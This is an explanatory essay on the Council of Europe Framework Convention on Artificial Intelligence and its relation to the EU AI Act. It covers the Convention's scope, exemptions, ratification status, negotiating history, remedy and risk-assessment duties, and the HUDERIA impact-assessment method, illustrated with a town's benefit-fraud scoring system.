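# The Council of Europe AI Convention and the EU's Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment

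## What the Convention and the AI Act are, and where they stand

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty on how AI may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and has been in force since August 2024. Both aim to keep the use of AI compatible with rights that people already have, such as privacy and equal treatment. The Convention places obligations on states, while the AI Act places them on companies and public authorities. Article 27 of the AI Act will require some of these companies and authorities to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system, which is broadly one used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as deciding on welfare benefits.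 This duty starts on 2 December 2027, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

### Two organisations, two bills of rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union and older than it. Its members include all 27 EU states, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. People often confuse the two organisations because they share a flag and because the EU has a "Council of the European Union", where its governments' ministers meet.

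| | Council of Europe | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 46 states | 27 states |
| Rights text | European Convention on Human Rights (1950) | EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| Who must respect it | All 46 member states | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |
| Court | European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | Court of Justice of the EU, Luxembourg |
| AI instrument | The Convention | The AI Act |
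| Whom that instrument binds | States that ratify it, and the EU | Companies and authorities, directly |

The Strasbourg court hears complaints under the 1950 treaty. It has no jurisdiction over the new one on AI.

The last row of the table matters most in practice. The main duties in the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) begin with "Each Party shall", where a Party is a state (or the EU) that has ratified it. Under Article 9, for example, each Party must adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability for the harm that AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 9 does not bind a bank directly. The bank's duties come from the laws its country passes, or already has, to comply with the treaty. The AI Act, as an EU regulation, applies directly in every member state. It places its duties on providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on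 the market, and on deployers, who use them professionally.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the Convention on the EU's behalf, provides for its implementation in the EU "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU's ratification therefore creates no new set of rules for companies there. A country outside the EU that joins the Convention takes on general principles, with a good deal of freedom in applying them, and none of the AI Act's detailed obligations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen therefore overstated the Convention's effect when the EU signed it in 2024 and she said, as Eunews reported, that "the European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global".

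The two instruments share a definition of AI, which both took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside this definition.

### How to judge an interference with a right

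In an approach based on fundamental rights, the first question is whether a use of AI interferes with a right that the person affected already holds. A film recommender that gets everybody's taste wrong is a bad product, but it probably doesn't interfere with any right. A face recognition system at the entrance to a demonstration interferes with private life and freedom of assembly, and the interference increases as the system works better.

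Most rights allow limits under certain conditions, so an interference with a right does not always violate it. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter sets the general conditions for limiting Charter rights. The law must provide for the limit, which must respect the essence of the right. The limit must also serve a genuine objective of general interest or protect the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate to that end. The European Convention on Human Rights has no single clause like this, but its articles on private life, religion, expression and assembly carry similar conditions, and the Strasbourg court asks whether an interference was "necessary in a democratic society".

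A town might want to use an AI system to select benefit claimants for fraud checks. The system would combine housing, energy and family records into a score, and inspectors would visit the homes of people with high scores. This would interfere with the claimants' private life and the protection of their personal data, so the town would have to justify it.

It first needs a legal basis, meaning a law that allows it to combine these records for this purpose and is clear enough for a claimant to foresee what will happen. If it has only a contract with a software firm, the plan fails at this step. The plan probably leaves the essence of the right intact, since a claimant whose energy use feeds into a score still has a private life. This would be much harder to argue if the system read all their private messages. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim.

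Necessity is harder to assess. Suppose the system flags 1,000 of the town's 10,000 claimants, and 100 of those turn out to be cheating. A plain comparison with tax records, which is less intrusive, flags 300 and catches 90. If the comparison caught the same 100, the AI system would be unnecessary, because a less intrusive method would work equally well. But it catches ten fewer, so the town can still argue that it needs the AI system. Inspectors would visit 900 innocent households under the AI system and 210 under the comparison. The test of proportionality in the narrow sense is whether detecting ten more frauds justifies those 690 additional visits.

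That looks difficult to defend, though a court would want to know how large the frauds were, what the inspectors do when they arrive, and whether the flagged households belong disproportionately to one ethnic group, which raises the separate question of discrimination. The test sets the order of the argument but not how much weight each consideration should get, and reasonable people will weigh ten frauds against 690 visits differently. The test is even harder to apply before a system is in use, when the town has only estimates of how many people the system will flag.

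According to paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), the official but non-binding commentary published with the treaty, no provision of the Convention is meant to create new human rights or human rights obligations. The provisions are meant to help each Party carry out its existing obligations where AI is involved. This seems slightly inconsistent with the same paragraph's reference to "various legally binding obligations" in the treaty. The two statements are compatible if the new duties are read as governing how a Party protects rights. A Party must now have measures on matters such as transparency, accountability and risk assessment, to protect rights it was already obliged to protect.

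The standard therefore differs from Party to Party. Article 4 refers to human rights obligations in "applicable international law" and in the Party's domestic law. For Norway, that includes the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court's case law. For Canada or Japan, which are outside that system, it means their own constitutions and worldwide treaties such as the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

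### How the Convention was made

Work on the Convention began in 2019, when the Council of Europe asked an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, to find out whether a treaty on AI was feasible. According to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), CAHAI completed its paper on the possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021, and a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member states' governments sit, instructed the CAI to produce a framework convention, a treaty of common principles that later instruments can supplement. The ministers wanted it to be "conducive to innovation".

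CAI negotiated the Convention from June 2022 to March 2024. The Explanatory Report lists eleven states that took part as observers alongside the member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and its delegation included staff from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and data protection supervisor. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also attended as observers.

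The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius on 5 September. It legally binds the states that ratify it, whereas earlier international texts on AI, such as the OECD's 2019 principles, were recommendations. The Berlin think tank GPPi calls the opening a landmark for this reason, but also describes the treaty as a product of "both ambition and compromise".

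### Signatures, ratifications and what is missing

A state that signs a treaty of this kind shows that it intends to join. It is bound by the obligations only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. Under Article 30(3), five signatories must consent to be bound by the Convention, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

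So far, only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Council of the European Union approved the treaty on 21 April, and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June. The Dutch government's treaty database, in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed the same 21 in late October 2026, with no other ratifications and no date of entry into force. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps the authoritative record, including any later changes.

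Some web pages give a different account. Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), a news item from the AI auditing firm BABL AI, includes an update dated August 2025 that gives 1 November 2025 as the date the treaty enters into force, following ratifications by the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova. The Dutch database lists none of the four as having ratified, and France is not a signatory in its own right. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking the British government when it would ratify.

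Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the required five but not towards the three, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. EU member states can't provide the missing ratifications either, because the EU claims exclusive competence over the Convention, meaning that only the EU may join.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argues that the EU alone may conclude the Convention. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU this exclusive power when an international agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". EU case law treats that condition as met where existing EU law already covers the area to a large extent. In the Commission's view, the AI Act does so because it and the Convention both cover public and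 private actors, both exclude national security, defence and most research, and share many duties. The legal test doesn't require the two to match exactly, and they differ in some ways. For example, the Convention lets each Party choose whether to apply its principles to private companies. The Council accepted the Commission's argument, and its decision provides that only the EU should become a party.

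The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state, in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. As an exception, if it can't get them, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the EU. But the Parties settle their voting rules by consensus in the year after the treaty enters into force, so this proposal is likely to come too late to help with the first five ratifications.

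The three ratifications must therefore come from Council of Europe members outside the EU. Of these 19 members, 15 have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The fourth ratification could come from any of them or from one of the five signatories outside Europe, which are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

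None of the larger candidates looks close to ratifying. Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records Lord Clement-Jones asking in the House of Lords on 3 February when the United Kingdom will ratify, and the minister answering with a general account of British work in international forums. He asked again on 23 June. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the Convention is flexible and creates no new human rights obligations, but again gave no date. Her description makes ratification sound easy, so the obstacle is probably that it is a low priority.

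Switzerland has a clearer but slow plan. Its government decided in early 2025 to ratify the Convention and signed it that March. According to Burkhalter, in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, the justice ministry had until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for public consultation. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the date for the consultation, after which the draft goes to parliament. Norway and Ukraine have filed declarations on how they will deal with private companies, which suggests some preparation, but neither had ratified by late October. Even if four suitable signatories ratified in December 2026, the Convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

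The United States signed the Convention on the first day, under President Biden. A senior official in his administration told the Financial Times that the administration saw "significant added value" in the Council of Europe's work on AI, according to the Greek newspaper Protothema. The Dutch database shows no US action since then, neither a ratification nor a declaration about private companies, though a signatory can wait until it ratifies to make that declaration. A US ratification would count towards the five needed for the Convention to enter into force but, like the EU's, not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states.

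## Deciding who is covered: private companies, national security, defence and research

A state that joins the Convention must first work out which uses of AI the treaty covers. Article 3 sets part of the scope and leaves the rest to the state (Council of Europe, 2024). It starts with activities at any stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state's obligations then depend on who carries out the activity and for what purpose.

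### Public bodies and their contractors

Each Party must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. Paragraphs 27 and 28 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report define both groups broadly. Public authorities include ministries, municipalities, independent agencies and private persons who exercise official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf when, for example, it provides a public service under contract. So the treaty would still cover the town that wanted to score benefit claimants if it left the scoring to a software firm.

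### The choice for other companies

The duty is looser for the rest of the private sector. A Party must "address risks and impacts" from companies' AI in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, and must declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will do so. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all the treaty's substantive duties, including those on transparency, remedies and risk assessment.

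According to paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report, a Party must take measures, not merely acknowledge the risks. These measures can be administrative or even voluntary, so a government might rely on a code of conduct that companies can choose to sign. Babická and Giacomin, writing at the International Commission of Jurists, object in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report clarifies what "other appropriate measures" can be. This is slightly overstated, since paragraph 20 lists kinds of measure, such as guidance and industry agreements. But neither text contains a test of how well a measure must work.

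Three of the 21 signatories have filed declarations, which appear in full in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared in September 2024 that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. In May 2025, Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any. Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and will eventually have to adopt the AI Act's rules, so its companies may end up with stricter duties than its declaration implies. The EU declared in May 2026 that it will apply the chapters to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act.

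The reference to the AI Act makes the EU's declaration narrower than Norway's, though the two look equally strict. Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. For other systems, it bans a few practices, requires some disclosure (for example, that a person is talking to a chatbot) and regulates the developers of general-purpose models. The Convention's Chapters II to VI have no high-risk threshold. Their duties apply to any system that could interfere with rights, and increase with the severity and probability of harm.

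Social media feeds fall into this gap. Paragraph 18 of the Explanatory Report lists algorithmic content selection among the uses whose effects on rights a Party should consider. The AI Act does not classify such systems as high-risk unless they are meant to sway votes, so it does not require a platform to assess how its feed affects users' rights. The EU can partly answer this by pointing to its declaration, which adds that other EU law "may also apply". The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess such risks, and data protection and equality law bind smaller ones too. A small platform may still have no general duty to consider how its recommendations affect freedom of expression, for example. The EU would probably have to argue that Article 1(2) of the Convention, which allows lighter measures for smaller risks, permits this.

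The declaration also refers only to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. Read literally, it leaves out a company that develops a system in the EU but sells it only abroad, although the Convention covers development as well. The high-risk rules, which are the main part of the law the EU relies on, start only in December 2027, so the EU could be bound by the Convention for some months before they apply.

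### National security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it can also cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service. Article 3(2) grants the exemption "with the understanding that" such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence service that interferes with private life therefore still has to justify this under human rights law, but the state does not have to apply the Convention's own duties, such as those on transparency, risk assessment and remedies.

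Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report limits this exemption. Dual-use systems, which serve national security and other purposes, remain covered for the other purposes. Ordinary policing also remains covered, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. The Convention does not define national security, so a state has some room to decide where it begins. A police operation against a violent protest group could plausibly count as either ordinary policing or national security.

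The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Article 3(4) takes its wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. A Party cannot opt to bring its army's AI under the treaty, though it can apply the same standards under its own law. The exclusion does not suspend human rights law. Babická and Giacomin point out that the European Convention on Human Rights has a clause on derogations in wartime, which would make little sense if that convention did not apply to defence.

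Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Babická and Giacomin fear that the exclusion prevents an early check and lets developers build systems that violate rights by design. Paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report partly addresses this concern. Once a developer makes a system available, the system must in principle comply with the Convention, including in how the developer designed and built it.

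Neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report specifies to whom a system must be available before this exemption ends, so it is unclear how the exemption applies when a developer uses an unreleased model internally. The AI Act's definition of putting a system into service expressly includes a developer's own use, but the Convention has no such wording. If "available for use" includes use by employees, the exemption ends as soon as staff start working with the model. If it means use by customers or the public, the exemption can last much longer. Under either reading, the exemption covers only research and development, so it would not apply to recruitment, such as when a company uses its unreleased model to rank job applicants.

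The harder case is a model that writes code or runs experiments for the developer's own research. The exemption would probably cover this if a model counts as available only when outsiders can use it, unless the model can affect other people's rights, for instance by searching their personal data. If the exemption doesn't apply, the developer's duties still depend on what its state has declared, because it is a private company.

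### The same software in five places

Suppose that five organisations use the same program, which compares a face on camera with a set of stored photographs.

| User and purpose | Does the Convention apply? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| City police looking for a robber | Yes, in full | A link to national security, such as a suspected foreign agent |
| Intelligence service tracking a suspected spy | Only if the state chooses to apply it | Use for a purpose unrelated to national security |
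| Army identifying enemy fighters | No | Use outside defence, such as helping to find a missing child |
| Shop looking for banned customers | It depends on the state's declaration | Running the search on behalf of the police |
| Laboratory testing unreleased software on volunteers' photographs | Probably not | Testing it on passers-by in a railway station |

Several of these cases may have the same effect on the person whose face the program matches, but the answers differ because they depend on who runs the program and for what purpose.

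The shop's case also shows that the EU's choice can be more demanding. In Norway, the principles and duties of Chapters II to VI would apply to the shop. In Ukraine, whatever measures the government chooses would apply. In the EU, searching shoppers' faces for matches with a watchlist is remote biometric identification. Where the law permits this, the AI Act lists it as high-risk, and the shop and its supplier would have far more detailed duties than the Convention contains.

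### How the scope changed during the negotiations

Critics say the negotiators weakened the treaty. Readers can check this for the scope article by comparing the published drafts: the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) from January, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) from July, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) from December.

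| | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered alongside public bodies | Covered by one general rule | Competing options, one with a weaker duty for companies | Each state chooses how to address the risks |
| National security | No exemption | Exceptions to the principles, where existing law permits | Four competing wordings | States need not apply the treaty |
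| National defence | Outside | Treated like national security | Outside, as a proposal | Outside |
| Research and development | No exemption | Outside, unless testing or use could affect rights | Competing options | Outside before release, unless testing could affect rights |

The charge is right about private companies. The January draft applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", although its article on companies focused on essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, dates the removal of direct regulation of companies to July. The July draft dropped the words about private actors, but its general rule still covered any system that could interfere with rights, regardless of who ran it. The decisive change seems to have come in December,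 when one option applied the treaty to public authorities and required only "appropriate steps" for private entities. That option still aimed to realise the Convention in the private sector, whereas the final text lets a state address the risks by other means.

It is also right about national security. Three of the four December wordings mentioned "essential" security interests and exempted activities only "if" they complied with international law. The final text omits "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which reads less like a condition. One December option was weaker than the final text, because it would have protected any measures that a Party "determines are necessary" for its security, subject to its obligations under international law.

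The charge fails for defence, which the January draft already excluded. The July draft had no separate exclusion, but delegations brought up the Statute's limit on defence at the committee's seventh session that autumn, according to the Council of Europe's record. The evidence on research is mixed. The January draft had no research exemption, but the final exemption is narrower than July's because it covers only systems not yet made available for use.

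The January and July drafts were also proposals by the committee's chair for states to negotiate over. The negotiators therefore weakened an opening text that governments had not yet agreed to.

### Who asked for what

It is hard to tell which government wanted which change. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the negotiating papers in 2025 and learned that states' positions are not public. The Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the official report of the January 2024 session, records discussion of private actors, national security and defence without naming any state.

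Outside accounts agree on the main point. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate at that session over an American-led effort to limit the treaty's obligations to public bodies, with Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatening not to sign. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that name the same states except Canada. Governments' written comments from September 2022, published in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, add a little support, since the British comments, unlike several others, did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector.

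Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the European Commission offered an "opt-out" on private companies to accommodate the United States. The Commission itself had little reason to resist rules for companies, as the AI Act was about to regulate them anyway. According to Babická and Giacomin, it also lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed solely for national security and defence, in line with the AI Act. American pressure explains the loose duty on companies better than it explains the exemptions.

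The argument for these concessions is that they brought in more states. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, described the treaty as a standard "supported by states in different continents", as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reports. All five states that reportedly resisted rules for companies have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the concessions have not yet secured their membership.

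In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group open only to potential Parties, so most non-governmental organisations could not watch the negotiations. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), six organisations, among them AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked in January 2023 to join the group or at least observe it. The delegations of four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision. Statewatch relays a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had requested the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's sources said that the secretariat had recorded the proposal in the minutes as if the committee had adopted it, whereas the official report treats it as a properly taken decision.

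The chair replied that the observers still had a say, because a plenary meeting would come before and after each drafting session. All participants would receive the new text with reasons for the changes and could comment on it. This arrangement appears to have failed on the scope article. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), attended the plenaries on its behalf. In PACE's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she writes that the drafting group settled the final compromises, particularly on scope, at the very last stage, leaving the plenary "no time for meaningful analysis and debate". At the final session, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions complained about the draft's content and how the committee had examined it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy joined the complaint,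 according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024).

### The objections and the replies

In January, the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) asked the negotiators to use as their baseline the report of CAHAI, the committee that had done the preparatory work for the treaty. A joint civil society statement in July, presented in the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), called for a broad scope and no blanket exemptions for national security or defence.

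The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' handling of personal data, raised concerns about the draft as the last session opened in March 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published EDPS statement regarding plenary meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the Supervisor doubted that the draft would be an effective legal framework, wanted a level playing field for those who develop and use AI in Europe, and was concerned that the draft lacked "red lines" against unacceptable uses. Letting each country choose how to cover private companies works against a level playing field, since the same product can bring full duties in one country and a voluntary code in the next.

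The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee made the most detailed case. In the draft opinion that Ævarsdóttir prepared, PACE calls the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and argues that it conflicts with the Strasbourg court's case law, under which states must protect people from abuses by private actors. But Article 3(1)(b) forbids a Party to limit its existing human rights obligations when it deals with private companies, so a Council of Europe member that chooses "other appropriate measures" must still protect its residents from such abuses. States outside the Strasbourg system may have weaker existing obligations, and they include several of the states that reportedly wanted companies left out.

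The draft opinion proposed to delete the defence exclusion and to let a Party restrict the treaty only where this was "necessary" for national security or defence. In *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called on the Committee of Ministers to adopt the Assembly's recommendations. The ministers did not adopt those on scope. The Article 3 they adopted in May is the same in substance as the one in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which they had sent to the Assembly in March.

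Supporters can also point out that a declaration is a public commitment. Every Party must state its choice and, under Article 24, report within two years on what it has done about public and private actors. The declaration may reveal little at first. Ukraine's names no measures, so nobody can hold the government to them, but the later report should contain more.

The drafters expected practice to grow stricter. According to paragraph 30 of the Explanatory Report, they thought that Parties that do not apply the chapters to companies would develop their approaches as their regulation evolved, and PACE hopes that peer pressure will help. The treaty does not guarantee stricter practice, because a Party may amend its declaration at any time and Article 3 does not stop it from replacing full application of the chapters with "other appropriate measures".

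## Carrying out the Convention's duties, and who checks

Chapters II to V of the Convention set out what a Party must do about the uses of AI it has to cover. The most general duty, in Article 4, is to have measures that keep activities involving AI consistent with the Party's human rights obligations. According to paragraph 41 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the Party has to review its existing laws and institutions and ensure that they are "sufficient and effective" for AI. Article 5 also requires measures to protect democratic institutions, judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely, for example by defending elections against foreign cyberattacks.

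Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Some are fairly concrete. Transparency includes ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Accountability means that someone can trace a harmful decision to a person or organisation that must answer for it. Equality includes the ban on discrimination and measures to overcome existing inequalities. Safe innovation refers to test environments that a regulator supervises.

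The drafters deliberately kept these principles general. The town in the earlier example could not work out from them alone whether it may score benefit claimants for fraud checks. The articles on remedies and risk management are more specific.

### Remedies and safeguards

People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, or can't find out enough to object. Article 14 therefore requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, "to the extent remedies are required" by the Party's international obligations. It supports them with three more specific duties. A Party must have measures to ensure that:

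- organisations keep records of systems that could significantly affect human rights and of how they use them, and give these to the bodies authorised to see them and, where appropriate, to the people affected;
- this information is sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where relevant, the use of the system itself;
- they have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

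Suppose the town's system flags a claimant, an inspector visits her home and the town stops her benefit. To contest this, she would need to know that a system selected her, which records it used and which factors counted against her. The town might reply that it relied on the inspector's findings, so the score did not "substantially inform" its decision. That argument is plausible for the decision to stop her benefit, but hardly plausible for the decision to visit her home, which interfered with her private life.

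Paragraphs 101 and 102 of the Explanatory Report let each Party decide, in line with its human rights obligations, what counts as "significantly" and "substantially". Two Parties could therefore treat the same claimant differently and both comply with the Convention. A Party may also restrict the information for reasons such as public order and security.

Article 15(1) requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The Explanatory Report gives the example of human review before or after a decision, by reviewers who should have the necessary competence, training and authority. An official with no power to change a system's score would not meet this description. Under Article 15(2), a Party must seek to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. This would probably apply to a chatbot on a government website, but not where the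 use of AI is obvious or where notice would defeat the purpose, as in some police work.

Stoyanova shows that the first drafts gave individuals rights, including rights to see the relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft dropped most of these but kept the right to know, with the option of dealing with a human instead where appropriate. The final text replaces that right with a duty on states to seek to ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI system.

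### Managing risks

Article 16 requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must:

1. take account of the system's context and intended use;
2. take account of how severe and how probable its effects are;
3. consider, where appropriate, the views of those affected;
4. apply repeatedly throughout the system's life;
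5. include monitoring;
6. include documentation of the risks, the effects and the way of managing them;
7. require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes.

The Convention places the duty to assess risks on the state. According to paragraph 107 of the Explanatory Report, a Party can assess risks itself by sorting uses of AI into risk classes, require the responsible organisations to assess them, or do both. It can also limit the organisations' duty to certain categories of system. The Convention therefore does not necessarily require an organisation that uses AI to make its own assessment, whereas Article 27 of the AI Act places that duty directly on certain deployers.

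Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention itself prohibits no particular use, and each Party decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them.

### How strong the duties are

The strength of each duty depends partly on its verb.

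| Wording | Example | What it demands, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Procedural safeguards, Article 15(1) | The result itself |
| "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Accountability, Article 9 | Measures that can achieve the result |
| "shall seek to ensure" | Notice of dealing with a machine, Article 15(2) | A genuine effort |
| "is called upon to enable" | Supervised test environments, Article 13 | An invitation, with no firm duty |

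However, an article's verb can be a misleading guide to how much the article adds to a Party's existing duties. Article 15(1) has the strongest verb, but it guarantees safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", and the Party already had to provide most of these. Article 16 uses the weaker "adopt or maintain" but probably adds more new duties.

"Adopt or maintain" lets a Party rely on laws it already has. Under paragraph 17 of the Explanatory Report, old and new measures may be "equally sufficient", and under paragraph 21, general laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, can count. Under paragraph 20, circulars, internal processes or court decisions may be enough without legislation, and appropriate administrative measures can satisfy any duty to adopt or maintain "measures".

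A state whose laws already meet most of the Convention's requirements could ratify it, list those laws and change little. But under paragraphs 18 and 19, it is still expected to assess the risks before deciding whether its existing measures are enough. Many states would probably find gaps, since a general privacy law is unlikely to require testing before first use or records detailed enough for someone to contest a decision.

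Defenders of framework treaties usually argue that they set a common minimum, which later instruments can tighten. According to Stoyanova, the feasibility study for the Convention gave three reasons for choosing this form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

Tightening the treaty would be difficult. Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect only when every Party has accepted it, so one government can block it. A separate protocol could bind only the states that join it, but the Convention doesn't oblige states to negotiate one.

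Stoyanova also argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker, and that the Convention's principles could guide how human rights standards develop. The Strasbourg court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so its judgments could make these principles more precise. That seems plausible, but it would take years and directly help only people in states under the court's jurisdiction.

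### HUDERIA, step by step

The Council of Europe has developed a non-binding method, HUDERIA, for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The latest edition, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (April 2026), combines the general method, which the Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, with detailed questions for the first stage, approved a year later. Public bodies and companies can use it, in whole or in part.

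In the first stage, the town would analyse the context. It would describe the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects. It would then look for risk factors in the setting where it plans to use the system, in the system's design and in the way staff will operate it. Next, it would map the possible effects on rights and make a first estimate of their scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.

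This stage ends with triage. The process can stop here if the system is unlikely to affect rights, or if the town rejects it as incompatible with them. The town would also consider what HUDERIA calls "zero questions", such as whether an existing method would solve the problem better. In this case, the plain comparison with tax records would be a serious alternative.

The second stage is to engage the people affected, including those with little influence over how the town uses the system. The town's team would consider what its members might overlook because of their own backgrounds, set objectives and choose a suitable way to consult claimants. HUDERIA makes this stage optional.

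In the third stage, the town would examine the four variables in more depth, asking how each harm could occur and who would suffer most. For instance, the town can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it may be unable to reverse an eviction that followed.

The fourth stage produces a mitigation plan that assigns responsibilities. Under HUDERIA, the first choice is to avoid harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position and, as a last resort, to compensate them. The town would then review the assessment throughout the system's life, for example when the data, the law or the system's use changes.

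HUDERIA has no fixed numerical scale or threshold for deciding when a risk is too high. It illustrates the number of people affected with examples, from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to an identity platform for over 50 million people, but attaches no consequences to these sizes. Users can combine the four variables with a formula, a matrix or their own judgement. Two towns could therefore both apply the method correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

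Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation tested the method in 2024 and 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*, report that each participating company worked with a legal mentor. Their products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app and a tool that fills out doctors' reports. Participants asked for training in human rights, help assessing compliance with the AI Act at the same time, and more examples of how to judge severity for different groups. The last request suggests the missing scale causes difficulty in practice.

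Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot successful, but they give no figures on how much it changed the products or reduced harm. They are not independent observers, because Leslie works at Queen Mary University of London, whose researchers helped develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government. The ministry has since added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a programme in which start-ups develop products with access to regulators.

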